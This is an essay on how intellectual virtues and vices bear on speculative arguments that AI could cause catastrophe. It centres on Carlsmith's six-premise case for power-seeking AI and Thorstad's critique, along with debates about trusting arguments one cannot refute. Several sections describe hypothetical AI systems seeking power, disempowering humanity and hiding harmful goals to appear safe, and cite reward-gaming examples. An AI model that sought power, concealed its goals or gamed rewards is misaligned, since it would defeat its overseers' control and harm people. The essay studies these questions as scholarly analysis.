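# Intellectual virtues and vices in weighing speculative arguments for AI catastrophe

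## What are intellectual virtues, and what makes an argument about AI catastrophe speculative?

Some researchers and philosophers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a comparably grave and lasting loss. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that in 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Nobody has observed such a catastrophe, so the case for expecting one rests mainly on abstract reasoning, with few direct tests. That kind of support makes the argument speculative, whether or not the argument is good.

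Disagreement over speculative arguments for AI catastrophe often turns personal. People who give these arguments heavy weight are accused of being gullible, and people who dismiss them are accused of being closed-minded. Both accusations are about the person as well as the person's view. Virtue epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with such criticisms, explains good belief and good inquiry in terms of the thinker's qualities.

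### Two schools of virtue epistemology

Epistemology is the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. Many epistemologists ask whether the evidence supports each belief, while virtue epistemologists start with the person who holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, they explain what is good or bad about a belief by a trait of the person who formed it, such as excellent eyesight or hastiness, much as a virtue ethicist explains what is wrong with an act by the spite behind it. Ernest Sosa introduced the idea to contemporary philosophy in a 1980 paper, and philosophers have since disagreed about what an intellectual virtue is.

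Virtue reliabilists, such as Sosa and John Greco, count any stable power that gets a person to the truth as an intellectual virtue, including sight, memory, introspection and sound reasoning. Sosa's fuller definition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* reproduces, ties each virtue to an environment, a field of propositions and a set of conditions. A person has the virtue if, because of their inner nature, they would mostly reach the truth and avoid error in that field under those conditions. So a virtue in one field need not be a virtue in another. Someone who forecasts elections well may have no special ability to predict what machines that nobody has built yet will do. To judge whether a person reasons well about AI catastrophe, a reliabilist would want to know how often that way of reasoning succeeds on that subject, and most of that record is missing.

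Virtue responsibilists, such as Lorraine Code and Linda Zagzebski, use "intellectual virtues" to mean character traits such as fair-mindedness, carefulness, tenacity and courage. People cultivate these traits, which depend partly on motive. Code holds that intellectually virtuous people value "knowing and understanding how things really are". An observer can look for such traits long before anyone knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, by asking whether someone checked the argument, sought out its critics and cared whether it was true.

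Responsibilists and reliabilists both appeal to Aristotle. Zagzebski models the intellectual virtues on his moral ones, while reliabilists reply that Aristotle apparently thought of intellectual virtues as powers for reaching truth. Critics of this split cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy see no need to choose, since a good memory and an open mind are both ways of thinking well. In debates about AI catastrophe, an observer can assess the responsibilist traits now, but the reliabilist question of whether those traits lead people to the truth on this subject remains open.

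Sosa also compares beliefs to an archer's shots, which can be accurate (they hit), adroit (they show skill) and apt (they hit because of the skill). Someone who expected an AI catastrophe because of a film, and lived to see one begin, would have held an accurate belief but not an adroit one, while a careful sceptic could be adroit and wrong. How events turn out is therefore some evidence about who reasoned well, but it is a common mistake to treat it as conclusive.

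### The virtues and vices at issue

Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition describe a virtue as a mean between two vices, one of deficiency and one of excess. The mean is whatever the situation calls for, and it can lie close to one extreme. The virtuous response to a warning is therefore not necessarily halfway between belief and disbelief.

Intellectual humility is the clearest case of an intellectual virtue. Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues define it in *Intellectual Humility* (2015) as being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Arrogant people are often oblivious to their limitations, while servile people notice little else about themselves. Owning a limitation takes more than noticing it. The paper describes an associate dean who knows he is terrible at budgets, but overspends and blames his staff or the recession. People can also be humble about their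 weaknesses while judging their strengths accurately, so humility doesn't require a low opinion of oneself.

Jason Baehr describes intellectual courage as a disposition to persist in something aimed at a good such as truth or understanding, despite an apparent threat to one's own well-being. The threat might be prison or a ruined reputation. In *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons*, Fleisher places the virtue between cowardice and recklessness, and distinguishes it from recklessness by comparing expected benefit with expected harm. Risking death for the answer to a trivia question is reckless because the answer is worth so little.

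Baehr (2011) observes in *The Structure of Open-Mindedness* that open-mindedness appears on nearly every list of intellectual virtues, though it is far from clear what it amounts to. By his own definition, quoted in Philosophy News' *What is Open-mindedness*, an open-minded person is characteristically willing, and within limits able, to "transcend a default cognitive standpoint" in order to take up, or take seriously, the merits of a different one. If they are assessing whether a view is true, they must also adjust their beliefs or their confidence to fit the result. This condition rules out fixing the verdict in advance, but it allows a person to reject a view after a fair hearing.

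Closed-mindedness is the deficiency, which Heather Battaly, in Cardiff University's *What is Closed-Mindedness?* (2017), defines roughly as an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. These options include questions, sources and methods as well as ideas. Her example is Donald, who believes that poor Americans are lazy. He dismisses a mention of low wages as nonsense and scrolls past an article about lack of opportunity. Donald is dogmatic, meaning that he is closed-minded about alternatives to a belief he already holds. People aren't closed-minded for leaving most eccentric pamphlets unread, because those pamphlets aren't relevant options. Whether the argument for AI catastrophe is a relevant option is part of what people disagree about.

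Credulity is a disposition to accept claims on weaker grounds than they need. Alfano, Klein and de Ridder (2022), in *Social Virtue Epistemology*, list gullibility beside dogmatism among the intellectual vices. Credulity is one way of being too open. Its opposite is incredulity, a disposition to withhold belief despite good grounds, which Dolin (2025) counts as a vice in *Against obstructivism*.

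Philosophers disagree about what makes any of these traits a vice. For Quassim Cassam the answer lies in effects. Intellectual vices, in the words of Cardiff University's *How Closed-Mindedness Obstructs Effective Inquiry*, "systematically (though not invariably)" obstruct the gaining, keeping or sharing of knowledge. Dolin objects with the case of people who grew up under domineering know-it-alls, set out to be humble and overshot. They give up old beliefs too easily and form new ones too slowly, which gets in the way of knowledge, yet they hardly deserve blame. Dolin therefore wants bad motives in the theory. Kidd (2021), in *From vice epistemology to critical character epistemology*, thinks some vices are bad for their effects and others for the motives behind them. The choice affects how harsh a charge of credulity is. If effects are what count, an earnest and public-spirited person can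 be guilty of it; if motives count, the accuser has to show something about why the person believes. (Some philosophers doubt that trait labels are much use at all.)

### Carlsmith's argument in six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, is one of the most careful statements of the case for AI catastrophe. It starts from the idea that intelligent agents are a powerful force for changing the world, and that making agents far more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". People often support this by pointing out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from airtight, because chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled their fate, and because people can steer much of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees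 did nothing to steer human evolution.

The central idea is that an agent that makes plans will usually find power useful, because power helps with almost any objective. Agents with very different ends therefore have reason to want some of the same means, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Carlsmith contrasts the resulting danger with a nuclear accident, where contamination spreads and is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable agent with the wrong objectives would be trying to defeat the people who wanted to stop it.

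The premises concern AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans on the basis of models of the world. And those models represent reasonably well what the system would gain by having power over people. With the probabilities left out, and with each premise taking the earlier ones as given, Carlsmith's argument is that by 2070:

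1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, in any situation they would meet once deployed, than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with great effect, for example by causing more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
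5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat power-seeking as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk. Carlsmith's version is a good example because its steps are explicit.

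### Which premises could anyone observe in time?

The first two can be checked by ordinary observation. Engineers either build systems with the three properties or fail to, and what companies and governments spend and deploy shows how strong the incentives are.

The third is partly observable. Researchers have many small examples of AI systems that learned something other than what their designers intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a critical study of the argument, collects several. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that many such cases involve very simple systems and that none shows a failure on the scale the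 argument needs. Thorstad also grants that reassuring results have a weakness, since a system with the goal of disempowering people would hardly serve that goal by revealing it. A clean test record would therefore be weaker evidence of safety here than it would be for a bridge or a drug.

People could observe the fourth premise coming true before a full catastrophe, but at the scale Carlsmith specifies, that would already be a disaster. Smaller episodes could come earlier and do less harm, but people would have to infer how much they reveal about larger ones, and that inference is open to the same dispute as the rest of the argument.

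Nobody can observe the fifth premise coming true before the catastrophe, because the two are the same event. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that many readers, or their children, could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified, but confirmation of this premise would come too late to be useful.

The sixth claim differs from the others because it is a value judgement. No observation would settle it, though people can debate it as well today as they ever will. Thorstad lists some reasons philosophers might deny it: that adding people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better, that our descendants might suffer, or that our replacements might be wiser and more numerous than we are.

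The steps from the third premise to the fifth remain the most speculative, and they depend mostly on the idea of instrumental convergence. Thorstad divides that idea into increasingly strong claims. The weakest is that power would help an agent reach many possible goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents will in fact pursue power, and a much stronger one is that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. An AI system with several goals might likewise decline to trade all the others for power. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the strongest claim, not that the claim is false. Believers can answer that a risk can be worth worrying about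 without proof, but whether that answer is good enough depends on what the argument is supposed to justify.

### Attention, credence and action

Taking an argument seriously can mean studying it, believing its conclusion, or acting on it. 80,000 Hours says of human extinction through AI that "we're not certain, but we think the risk is worth taking very seriously", and has ranked AI risk as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. These positions are consistent because uncertainty describes a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1), while the ranking is about where people should put their effort.

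In *Attunement*, Gardiner suggests that dwelling on a risk is typically appropriate to the extent that people can manage it, or that the outcome is severe or probable, and typically inappropriate when the possibility is farfetched or insignificant. This guideline is hard to apply to AI catastrophe, which would be extremely severe but which critics call farfetched. Gardiner also shows that attention can mislead without any false beliefs. A person who constantly sees accurate news stories about violent crime by immigrants will probably overestimate how common it is. Similarly, someone who reads about AI catastrophe every day may overestimate its probability, and someone who never reads about it may underestimate it.

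A person can also study a theory while thinking it is probably false. Fleisher's example is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who won a Nobel Prize for showing that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. When they began, the evidence favoured the rival theory that excess acid was the cause. Fleisher argues that they still had good reasons to pursue the bacterial theory, because a theory can be promising as a line of research, and because a field does better when its members don't all work on the same idea. These reasons to investigate the theory don't make it more likely to be true, so moving straight from "worth investigating" to "probably right" would have been a mistake, even though the theory turned out to be right.

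Whether to act depends on credence, the stakes, how burdensome a remedy would be, and whether it would work. A small credence can justify a precaution that imposes little burden, but a useless precaution isn't justified however large the credence. People also can't avoid the question by declining to estimate the probability. Carlsmith sympathises with scepticism about forecasts decades ahead but thinks people can do better than "brute agnosticism", and points out that our actions often express bets about the future whether or not we have made a forecast.

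Suppose an engineer hears the argument, reads its defenders and critics, and works through its weak steps. She puts the chance that the conclusion is true at about one in fifty and can explain why. Then she gives her savings to the first group that promises to prevent the catastrophe, without asking whether its work would reduce the risk. Her attention to the argument was exemplary and her credence was defensible, but she acted badly.

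### The two charges

Critics who call believers in AI catastrophe credulous say that they have accepted an enormous conclusion on grounds too weak to support it. In the critics' view, each premise sounds plausible when it is introduced, but nobody can check the most important part of the argument in time, and its key terms are vague. Carlsmith concedes that many of the concepts are imprecise and urges readers to be wary of being misled by them. The critics think believers have mistaken a coherent story for evidence that it will happen, and that people may choose careers, spend money and pass laws because of this mistake.

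Critics who call dismissers of AI catastrophe arguments closed-minded say, first, that they reject the conclusion because it resembles science fiction or because nothing like it has happened before, without considering the premises. Donald treats low wages in the same way when he recognises the idea, finds it implausible and moves on. The critics add that waiting for direct evidence is risky when the decisive evidence would be the catastrophe itself, and that someone who chooses to wait without examining the argument has not weighed that risk.

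The charges concern different failings, so one person can be guilty of both, by believing the argument too quickly and then refusing to hear its critics. A person's conclusion alone is not enough to support either charge. Thorstad examined the reasoning in detail and remains unconvinced. Carlsmith finds the risk disturbingly substantial, but he calls the estimate behind that judgement "highly-unstable" and hopes above all that he has set out the argument clearly enough for others to dispute it.

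## Should you believe an argument you cannot refute?

Many people read the argument for AI catastrophe, find no false premise, and still don't believe the conclusion. Clever arguments have led people to many false beliefs, and some writers think that people who remain unconvinced by an argument they can't refute are often reasoning well. Their response can still look like evasion, because anyone who accepts the premises and sees that the conclusion follows seems obliged to accept the conclusion too.

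### Epistemic learned helplessness

In the Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls reading pseudohistory when he was young, in particular Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*. The book seemed so obviously right that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did, the rebuttals seemed just as obviously right, and then the replies to them made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. This went on for several more rounds.

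He escaped by reading other cranks. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, couldn't be a folk memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He had found all of them convincing and most of them had to be wrong, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now sides with the professors of archaeology. If someone offers him a brilliant new theory of the early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

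Alexander calls this epistemic learned helplessness and argues that it is the correct response for a Bayesian, someone who revises credences by the rules of probability. Evidence should raise a Bayesian's credence in a claim only to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is the reader's feeling of being convinced. If arguments for false claims convince her as often as arguments for true ones, that feeling is not evidence, and she should keep her prior, the credence she had before reading the argument.

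Most readers are at least somewhat more likely to be convinced by arguments for true claims than by arguments for false ones. A reader might have a prior of 1% for a certain kind of claim, and be convinced by 90% of arguments for true claims of that kind and 80% of arguments for false ones. Among 10,000 such claims, she would expect 100 to be true and 9,900 to be false, so she would be convinced of 90 true claims and 7,920 false ones. A convincing argument should therefore raise her credence in its conclusion only to 90 in 8,010, or about 1.1%. If only 20% of arguments for false claims convinced her, 90 of the 2,070 claims she found convincing would be true, and her credence should rise to about 4.3%.

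The table uses the same 1% prior and 90% rate for true claims, and adds the credence she should have when an argument does not convince her.

| How often arguments for false claims convince her | Credence if convinced | Credence if unconvinced |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 0.13% |
| 1% | 48% | 0.10% |

Two people with the same prior can both find Carlsmith's six premises compelling and rightly end up with very different credences, because one may be better than the other at telling good arguments from bad in this field. They can't find out how reliable they are by rereading the premises. The prior matters too. If a reader starts at 10%, and finds 90% of arguments for true claims convincing but also 20% of arguments for false ones, then being convinced should raise their credence to 33%.

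The same calculation applies to people who dismiss the argument. Someone who lowers her probability of catastrophe from 1% to almost zero because she finds Carlsmith's argument weak is also trusting her ability to tell good arguments from bad. She can't consistently say she is unable to judge Carlsmith's argument and then treat Thorstad's criticisms as decisive.

Alexander's reading of rival cranks was in effect a way to measure how often false theories convinced him. Few people have done anything similar for arguments about future technology, although reading Carlsmith and Thorstad one after the other is a start. A reader who finds each of them unanswerable in turn is in about the position that Alexander was in with Velikovsky. (The sum also assumes that she hears a fair sample of arguments, which she may not, since other people have usually filtered them first.)

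Alexander goes further than his own reasoning allows when he refuses to admit even the slightest possibility that a new theory of the Bronze Age is right. A reader who cannot evaluate the theory and has a prior of 1% should stay at 1% rather than fall to zero. The difference hardly matters in ancient history, but a 1% chance of human extinction might justify a good deal of precaution.

"Stick with your prior" is also poor guidance for someone who is still working out what her prior should be. Alexander takes his from professors who broadly agree with one another. A layperson can't do that on AI catastrophe, because hundreds of AI scientists have signed a public warning about it while other careful people think the case for it is weak.

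Alexander's other model of good helplessness is the medical profession. He once heard someone complain both that doctors ignore exciting new studies and that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. He thinks doctors ignore the studies because so many are wrong. They wait for repeated trials and for institutions to sift the results. This works for doctors because the trials eventually get done. No trial can show in time whether power-seeking AI would permanently disempower humanity, so a person who waits for one is in practice dismissing the argument.

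### Fantl's defence of the closed mind

Alexander's advice is for people who can't judge a field. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends the stronger claim that a person who knows a conclusion is false can spend a long time with an argument for it, find every step compelling, fail to find the flaw, lose no confidence, and still know that the conclusion is false. Fantl calls this view forward-looking dogmatism, using "dogmatism" to name a thesis about what knowledge can survive rather than a vice.

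In some cases you clearly shouldn't believe an argument you can't refute. Someone who can't spot the division by zero in a trick proof that 1 = 0 still knows that 1 isn't 0, and students baffled by Zeno's paradoxes still know that things move. These arguments fool hardly anyone, so they may seem a poor guide to serious disputes. Fantl therefore imagines a murderer who learns that somebody else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The fingerprints would persuade many people that he is innocent, and he can't explain how they got there, but he remembers the killing and still knows that he did it.

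The murderer has evidence that other people lack. Fantl wants his thesis to hold even without that advantage, when an argument would still convince many people who had all of your evidence. In disputes about vaccines, psychic powers and the existence of God, he thinks a person may have excellent support for a belief and still meet an argument against it that she can't fault. Fantl asks whether it would be a greater miracle for the well-supported belief to be wrong or for some clever person to have built a misleading argument, and he says he encounters clever, misleading arguments all the time.

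Fantl develops this into what he calls the Principle of Modesty. On any controversial question, some clever people want to make a persuasive case for the other side, and they often use methods that outsiders can't check. So even if you know the answer, there could easily be an argument against it that you couldn't fault without special training. Coming across such an argument shouldn't surprise you much, so it is only weak evidence that you're wrong. This is close to Alexander's reasoning, except that Fantl's person starts out knowing the answer. The modesty is about your ability to find mistakes, so you can remain as confident in your answer as before.

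Amateurs can find it easier than experts to keep their knowledge when they meet a counterargument they can't refute, provided that their own belief rests on something they are competent to judge. A statistician who can't find a flaw in a statistical argument has important evidence that the argument has none, because she would expect to find one if it were there, while a layperson's failure to find a flaw is only weak evidence. Fantl applies this to people who deny that psychic powers exist and who then meet a sophisticated statistical analysis of experiments that seem to show that they do.

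### Ballantyne's objections

Nathan Ballantyne, another philosopher, doubts that amateurs can rely on their sense that a claim is obviously false. That sense is reliable only if relevant evidence has trained it, and amateurs have had no such training in an unfamiliar subject. He also suggests that an amateur who can't fault an argument should become less confident that its conclusion is false, because an expert who found the argument flawless would have to do the same.

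In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies*, Fantl (2024) answers that the amateur can instead reason that the argument naturally looks worrying to her because she doesn't really understand it, but that she knows its conclusion is false and can presume an expert would find the mistake. If she learns that an expert tried and failed, she has new evidence and may lose her knowledge. On obviousness, Fantl points out that people don't need to be moral philosophers to know that certain acts are horribly wrong. Laypeople can also have other excellent grounds for belief, as they do for believing that the Earth goes round the Sun.

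The example of the Sun supports Fantl less than it might seem to, because most people know about the Earth's orbit from astronomers. They are relying on experts who agree, as Alexander does with archaeologists. An amateur is in a much weaker position when the experts are divided and she has only her own sense of what is obvious. Ballantyne's objection looks right in that case.

Fantl and Ballantyne also disagree about what open-mindedness is. For Fantl, being open-minded towards an argument requires being willing to become less confident in your own view if you have spent time on the argument, find its steps compelling and can't find a flaw. Ballantyne proposes that open-mindedness is a willingness to keep thinking. Fantl replies that he could study Zeno's arguments his whole life without ever worrying that nothing moves, and that this wouldn't make him open-minded about motion. By Fantl's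 standard, a sceptic who reads every new paper on AI catastrophe, but has already decided that none of them could change her mind, isn't open-minded about the subject.

Fantl discusses an earlier example of Ballantyne's about evidence that a person knows exists but hasn't seen. In it, you thought carefully about an economic question fifteen years ago, then got busy with work and family. A search now turns up thousands of results, some of which plainly challenge your view. Your old reasons still seem right to you, but Ballantyne argues that in many such cases the belief is no longer rational. Someone who decided in 2011 that AI catastrophe was farfetched, or that it was nearly certain, and hasn't looked into it since has much the same problem.

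### Following the argument where it leads

The opposite tradition takes its motto from Socrates, who said that a lover of inquiry must follow it wherever it leads. Marsh (2017), in *On the Socratic Injunction to Follow the Argument Where It Leads*, contrasts Socratics with Mooreans, who follow the philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore was more certain that he had hands than that the premises of a sceptic's argument that he couldn't know this were true. Marsh thinks that giving arguments their due is generally a virtue, and that failing to do so is a vice.

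In *Online Papers*, a collection of his work with short summaries, Thomas Kelly proposes that the Socratic ideal of following the argument involves "a kind of modalized reasonableness". Philosophers use "modal" to describe how things could have been, so the natural reading is that a person must hold a reasonable view and also be someone who would have responded reasonably if the arguments had pointed elsewhere. Someone who would have dismissed AI catastrophe however good the case for it was, or believed in it however bad the case was, does not meet this standard.

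Kelly's ideal of following the argument doesn't require anyone to believe whatever they can't refute. He defends Moorean replies to radical philosophical theories against the charge of dogmatism. In a passage that Fantl quotes with approval, he says that a person who can't fault an argument should ask what best explains the failure. The argument may have no flaw, or it may have one that the person isn't good enough to find. If the second explanation is better, the person should keep their original view. So Kelly and Fantl agree about a good deal, and following the argument includes following the evidence about one's own limitations.

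Philosophers disagree about whether you may ever ignore an argument altogether. Saul Kripke and Gilbert Harman raised a puzzle about this. If you know something, any evidence against it must be misleading, and it seems sensible to disregard evidence that you know is misleading. Knowing anything would then entitle you to ignore every objection to it. Fantl accepts this conclusion in some cases. He compares such knowledge to knowing that a glass contains petrol, which is normally a decisive reason not to drink from it. *Knowledge And Dogmatism* (2013), by contrast, argues that knowledge never entitles anyone to ignore evidence. Michael Veber treats the puzzle as a question about how to conduct inquiry, and recommends a policy of following the argument wherever it leads.

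Such a policy has an advantage whoever is right about the puzzle. People often think they know things they don't, and a person who ignores objections gives up one of the main ways of finding this out.

### Does anyone know that AI catastrophe won't happen?

Fantl's defence applies to people who know they are right, and he admits that he says little in his book about when they do. He compares his principle to the rule that you can serve a peanut-free dish to someone with a peanut allergy. The rule is true, but a cook who is wrong about the ingredients can kill someone while trying to follow it.

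To use Fantl's defence against Carlsmith, then, a reader would have to know that AI won't cause a catastrophe, and finding a catastrophe very unlikely isn't enough. Before a lottery draw, someone who holds one of a million tickets can be almost certain of losing, yet many philosophers would deny that she knows she will lose.

It is hard to see how anyone could know that the argument's conclusion is false. Nobody has lived alongside the systems that Carlsmith describes, so people who find the whole idea absurd have no experience of such systems to base that judgment on. The long record of failed predictions of the end of the world is good evidence, and a layperson can weigh it, but it supports a low credence rather than knowledge, because it has little to do with how AI systems will behave. The critics do not provide this knowledge either, since even Thorstad stops short of saying that the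 argument's strongest claim is false.

Marsh raises a similar doubt about using Moore's method to defend religious belief. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga imagines someone who, according to all the public evidence, committed a murder this morning, but who clearly remembers spending the morning on a walk in the woods. Plantinga thinks this person can rationally keep believing they are innocent, and that religious experience might outweigh objections to belief in God in the same way. Marsh replies that nobody has yet adequately defended this extension of Moore's method, and gives the same warning to secular critics who treat their own views as beyond challenge. A forecast about AI in 2070 is even less like Moore's knowledge that he has hands or a memory of a walk, because nobody has experienced the events it describes.

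Fantl's defence works against cruder claims. If someone argued that a company's spam filter would wipe out humanity within a week, a listener would know this was false even without finding the flaw in the argument. But more careful believers argue only that the chance of catastrophe over several decades is too large to ignore, and a sceptic who puts that chance at 2% may already agree.

People who believe catastrophe is coming can't use the defence either. Fantl's principle would let them disregard every critic only if they knew it was coming, and Carlsmith calls even his own estimate of the risk unstable.

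One part of Fantl's case still holds, because it doesn't depend on knowledge. An amateur can't be expected to find the flaw in a sophisticated argument about machine learning and the behaviour of rational agents, so her failure to find one should change her mind only a little. If she starts out sceptical, she therefore has a reason to remain fairly sceptical, but not to stop listening or treat the matter as closed.

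Kelly also proposes that you should take something for granted only if you know it is true and the expected benefit of doing so exceeds that of not doing so. Under the second condition, even someone who knew that AI was safe might have reason to keep checking, if checking took little effort and a mistake would be disastrous.

### When helplessness becomes excessive modesty

Some people who work on AI risk grant that most convincing arguments for strange conclusions are wrong, but reply that distrust of such arguments, carried too far, becomes excessive modesty. They mean refusing to trust your own reasoning merely because people with superficially similar beliefs have been wrong. Someone who took this modesty to its limit would conclude at breakfast that there was a one in three chance she was dreaming, because people spend about a third of their lives asleep. She would also divide her credence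 among the world's religions according to how many followers each has.

The silly cases show that a person may use what she knows about her own situation, as someone eating breakfast can, but not that she is good at judging arguments about AI. The people who make this reply therefore need a reason to think they reason better than earlier groups who expected the world to end. They point to their habits of thinking about the question for longer, practising making accurate forecasts and inviting others to attack their conclusions. In terms of the table, they are claiming that false arguments convince them 20% of the time rather than 80%. These habits probably help, but nobody has measured how much they help on this subject, and the members of a mistaken group would also tend to think they reasoned better than most.

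In Slate Star Codex, Alexander also reserves helplessness for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reason in most cases. But he thinks taking ideas seriously is a mistake for nearly everyone nearly all the time, or at least that people should first learn to tell which ideas are correct. In his view, intelligence alone doesn't protect people from bad arguments. He cites a finding that terrorists were disproportionately well-off and college-educated, many of them engineers, and suggests that a clever engineer who has never fallen for an argument too sophisticated for him has had no reason to become wary.

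Yet Alexander is glad that some people never become helpless. They are more likely to become terrorists, homeopaths or followers of Velikovsky, but he thinks they are also the only people who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong and get ordinary people to consider it. If everyone were helpless about AI, nobody would find out whether Carlsmith's argument is sound.

How well the policy suits someone depends on what they can check. Someone who has never studied AI and first meets the argument in a well-made video is close to Alexander's position with *Ages in Chaos* and has good reason to be slow to accept it. A machine-learning researcher who says she can't judge such arguments is usually being too modest, because she can examine the experiments behind the third premise and decide for herself how much they show.

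Many people fall between the two. They can't assess the whole argument, but they can judge one part of it, such as whether an agent with several goals would give up all the others for power. Judging the parts separately lets them use the competence they have, although small errors can add up when they combine their judgments.

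## How far should a long chain of reasoning be trusted?

People who judge an argument step by step usually multiply the probabilities of the steps to get an overall estimate. If an argument has five steps, each with a 90% chance of being true if the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. At 80% a step, it is about 33%, so a person can find every step likely and still have good reason to think the conclusion false.

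Extra detail tends to make a story more convincing, but it can only make the story less probable, because there is more to get wrong. People who judge by feel often miss this, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Anyone impressed by a vivid account of an AI takeover is at risk of making it. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps guards against the fallacy, but it can also make likely events look improbable, and people who worry about AI often accuse sceptics of that error.

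### Carlsmith's six numbers

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, in each case assuming that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building the systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
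| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The answer is about 5%, and Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022, about a year after making the report public, he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises' probabilities are enough to double the original 5%. If the first five were 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, with the sixth unchanged, the product would be 10%. Someone who now regards the first two premises as settled and keeps the other four numbers gets 9.9%.

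The two figures of 40% lower the total most. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but he is much less sure that it would be hard to build one that doesn't seek power in the circumstances it would actually meet. Testing might reveal many problems, and a system would pretend to be safe only if it had a particular pattern of incentives. On the fifth premise, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of disempowering humanity. A world that had suffered that much might still respond effectively.

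Carlsmith asks readers not to rely much on his numbers. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also worried that the number of premises was affecting the result, so he reworked the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in six steps and was trying to make the versions agree.

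### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of AI catastrophe, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing the stages an event must pass through, assigning each a probability, and multiplying them to get a misleadingly small number. In his main example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and so put his overall chance at 2%. Once Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

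Yudkowsky thinks the most important error in such estimates is failing to judge the probability of each stage on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. If a jar of sweets is equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue, the chance that the first hundred sweets are blue is one in three, the same as for the first sweet alone, because the first settles the colour of the rest. Trump's early victories were likewise evidence that Silver had misjudged the voters, so they made later victories more likely. A forecaster who knows this can still get it wrong, because imagining a surprise rarely changes people's minds as much as the surprise itself would.

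People also treat stages as compulsory when there are other routes to the same result, and they avoid extreme probabilities. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and someone splits it into 24 stages that must all succeed. Each stage would need a probability of about 99.6%, which sounds reckless. A cautious person who gives each stage 95% ends up with 29%. Yudkowsky thinks this trap is especially dangerous for people who have read a lot about overconfidence, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to keep adding stages.

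His most scathing example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed success at the earlier stages, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far likelier than the rest. He also resented the suggestion that his scepticism was motivated, since he would love cryonics to work. He wanted to see more examples of how the method had performed before anyone called it a fallacy. That was reasonable, because one surprising election is little evidence about a method in general, and good evidence that staged estimates usually come out too low is hard to find.

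### Why the steps rise and fall together

Several people who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for his six stages. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of stages, reviewers who gave one stage a higher probability tended to give the other a higher one too. Too few reviewers gave probabilities for this to prove much, but the pattern makes sense. Someone who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps is likely to think both that AI will be hard to make safe and that it could overpower people quickly.

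This matters even to a person working alone. Suppose you think two views of AI are equally likely. On the gloomy view, each of five steps to catastrophe has a 90% chance, and on the cheerful view each has a 10% chance. The gloomy view implies a 59% chance of catastrophe and the cheerful view almost none, so your probability should be about 30%, halfway between them. If you instead averaged the two views at each step, you would get 50% for every step, and multiplying the five together would give only 3%.

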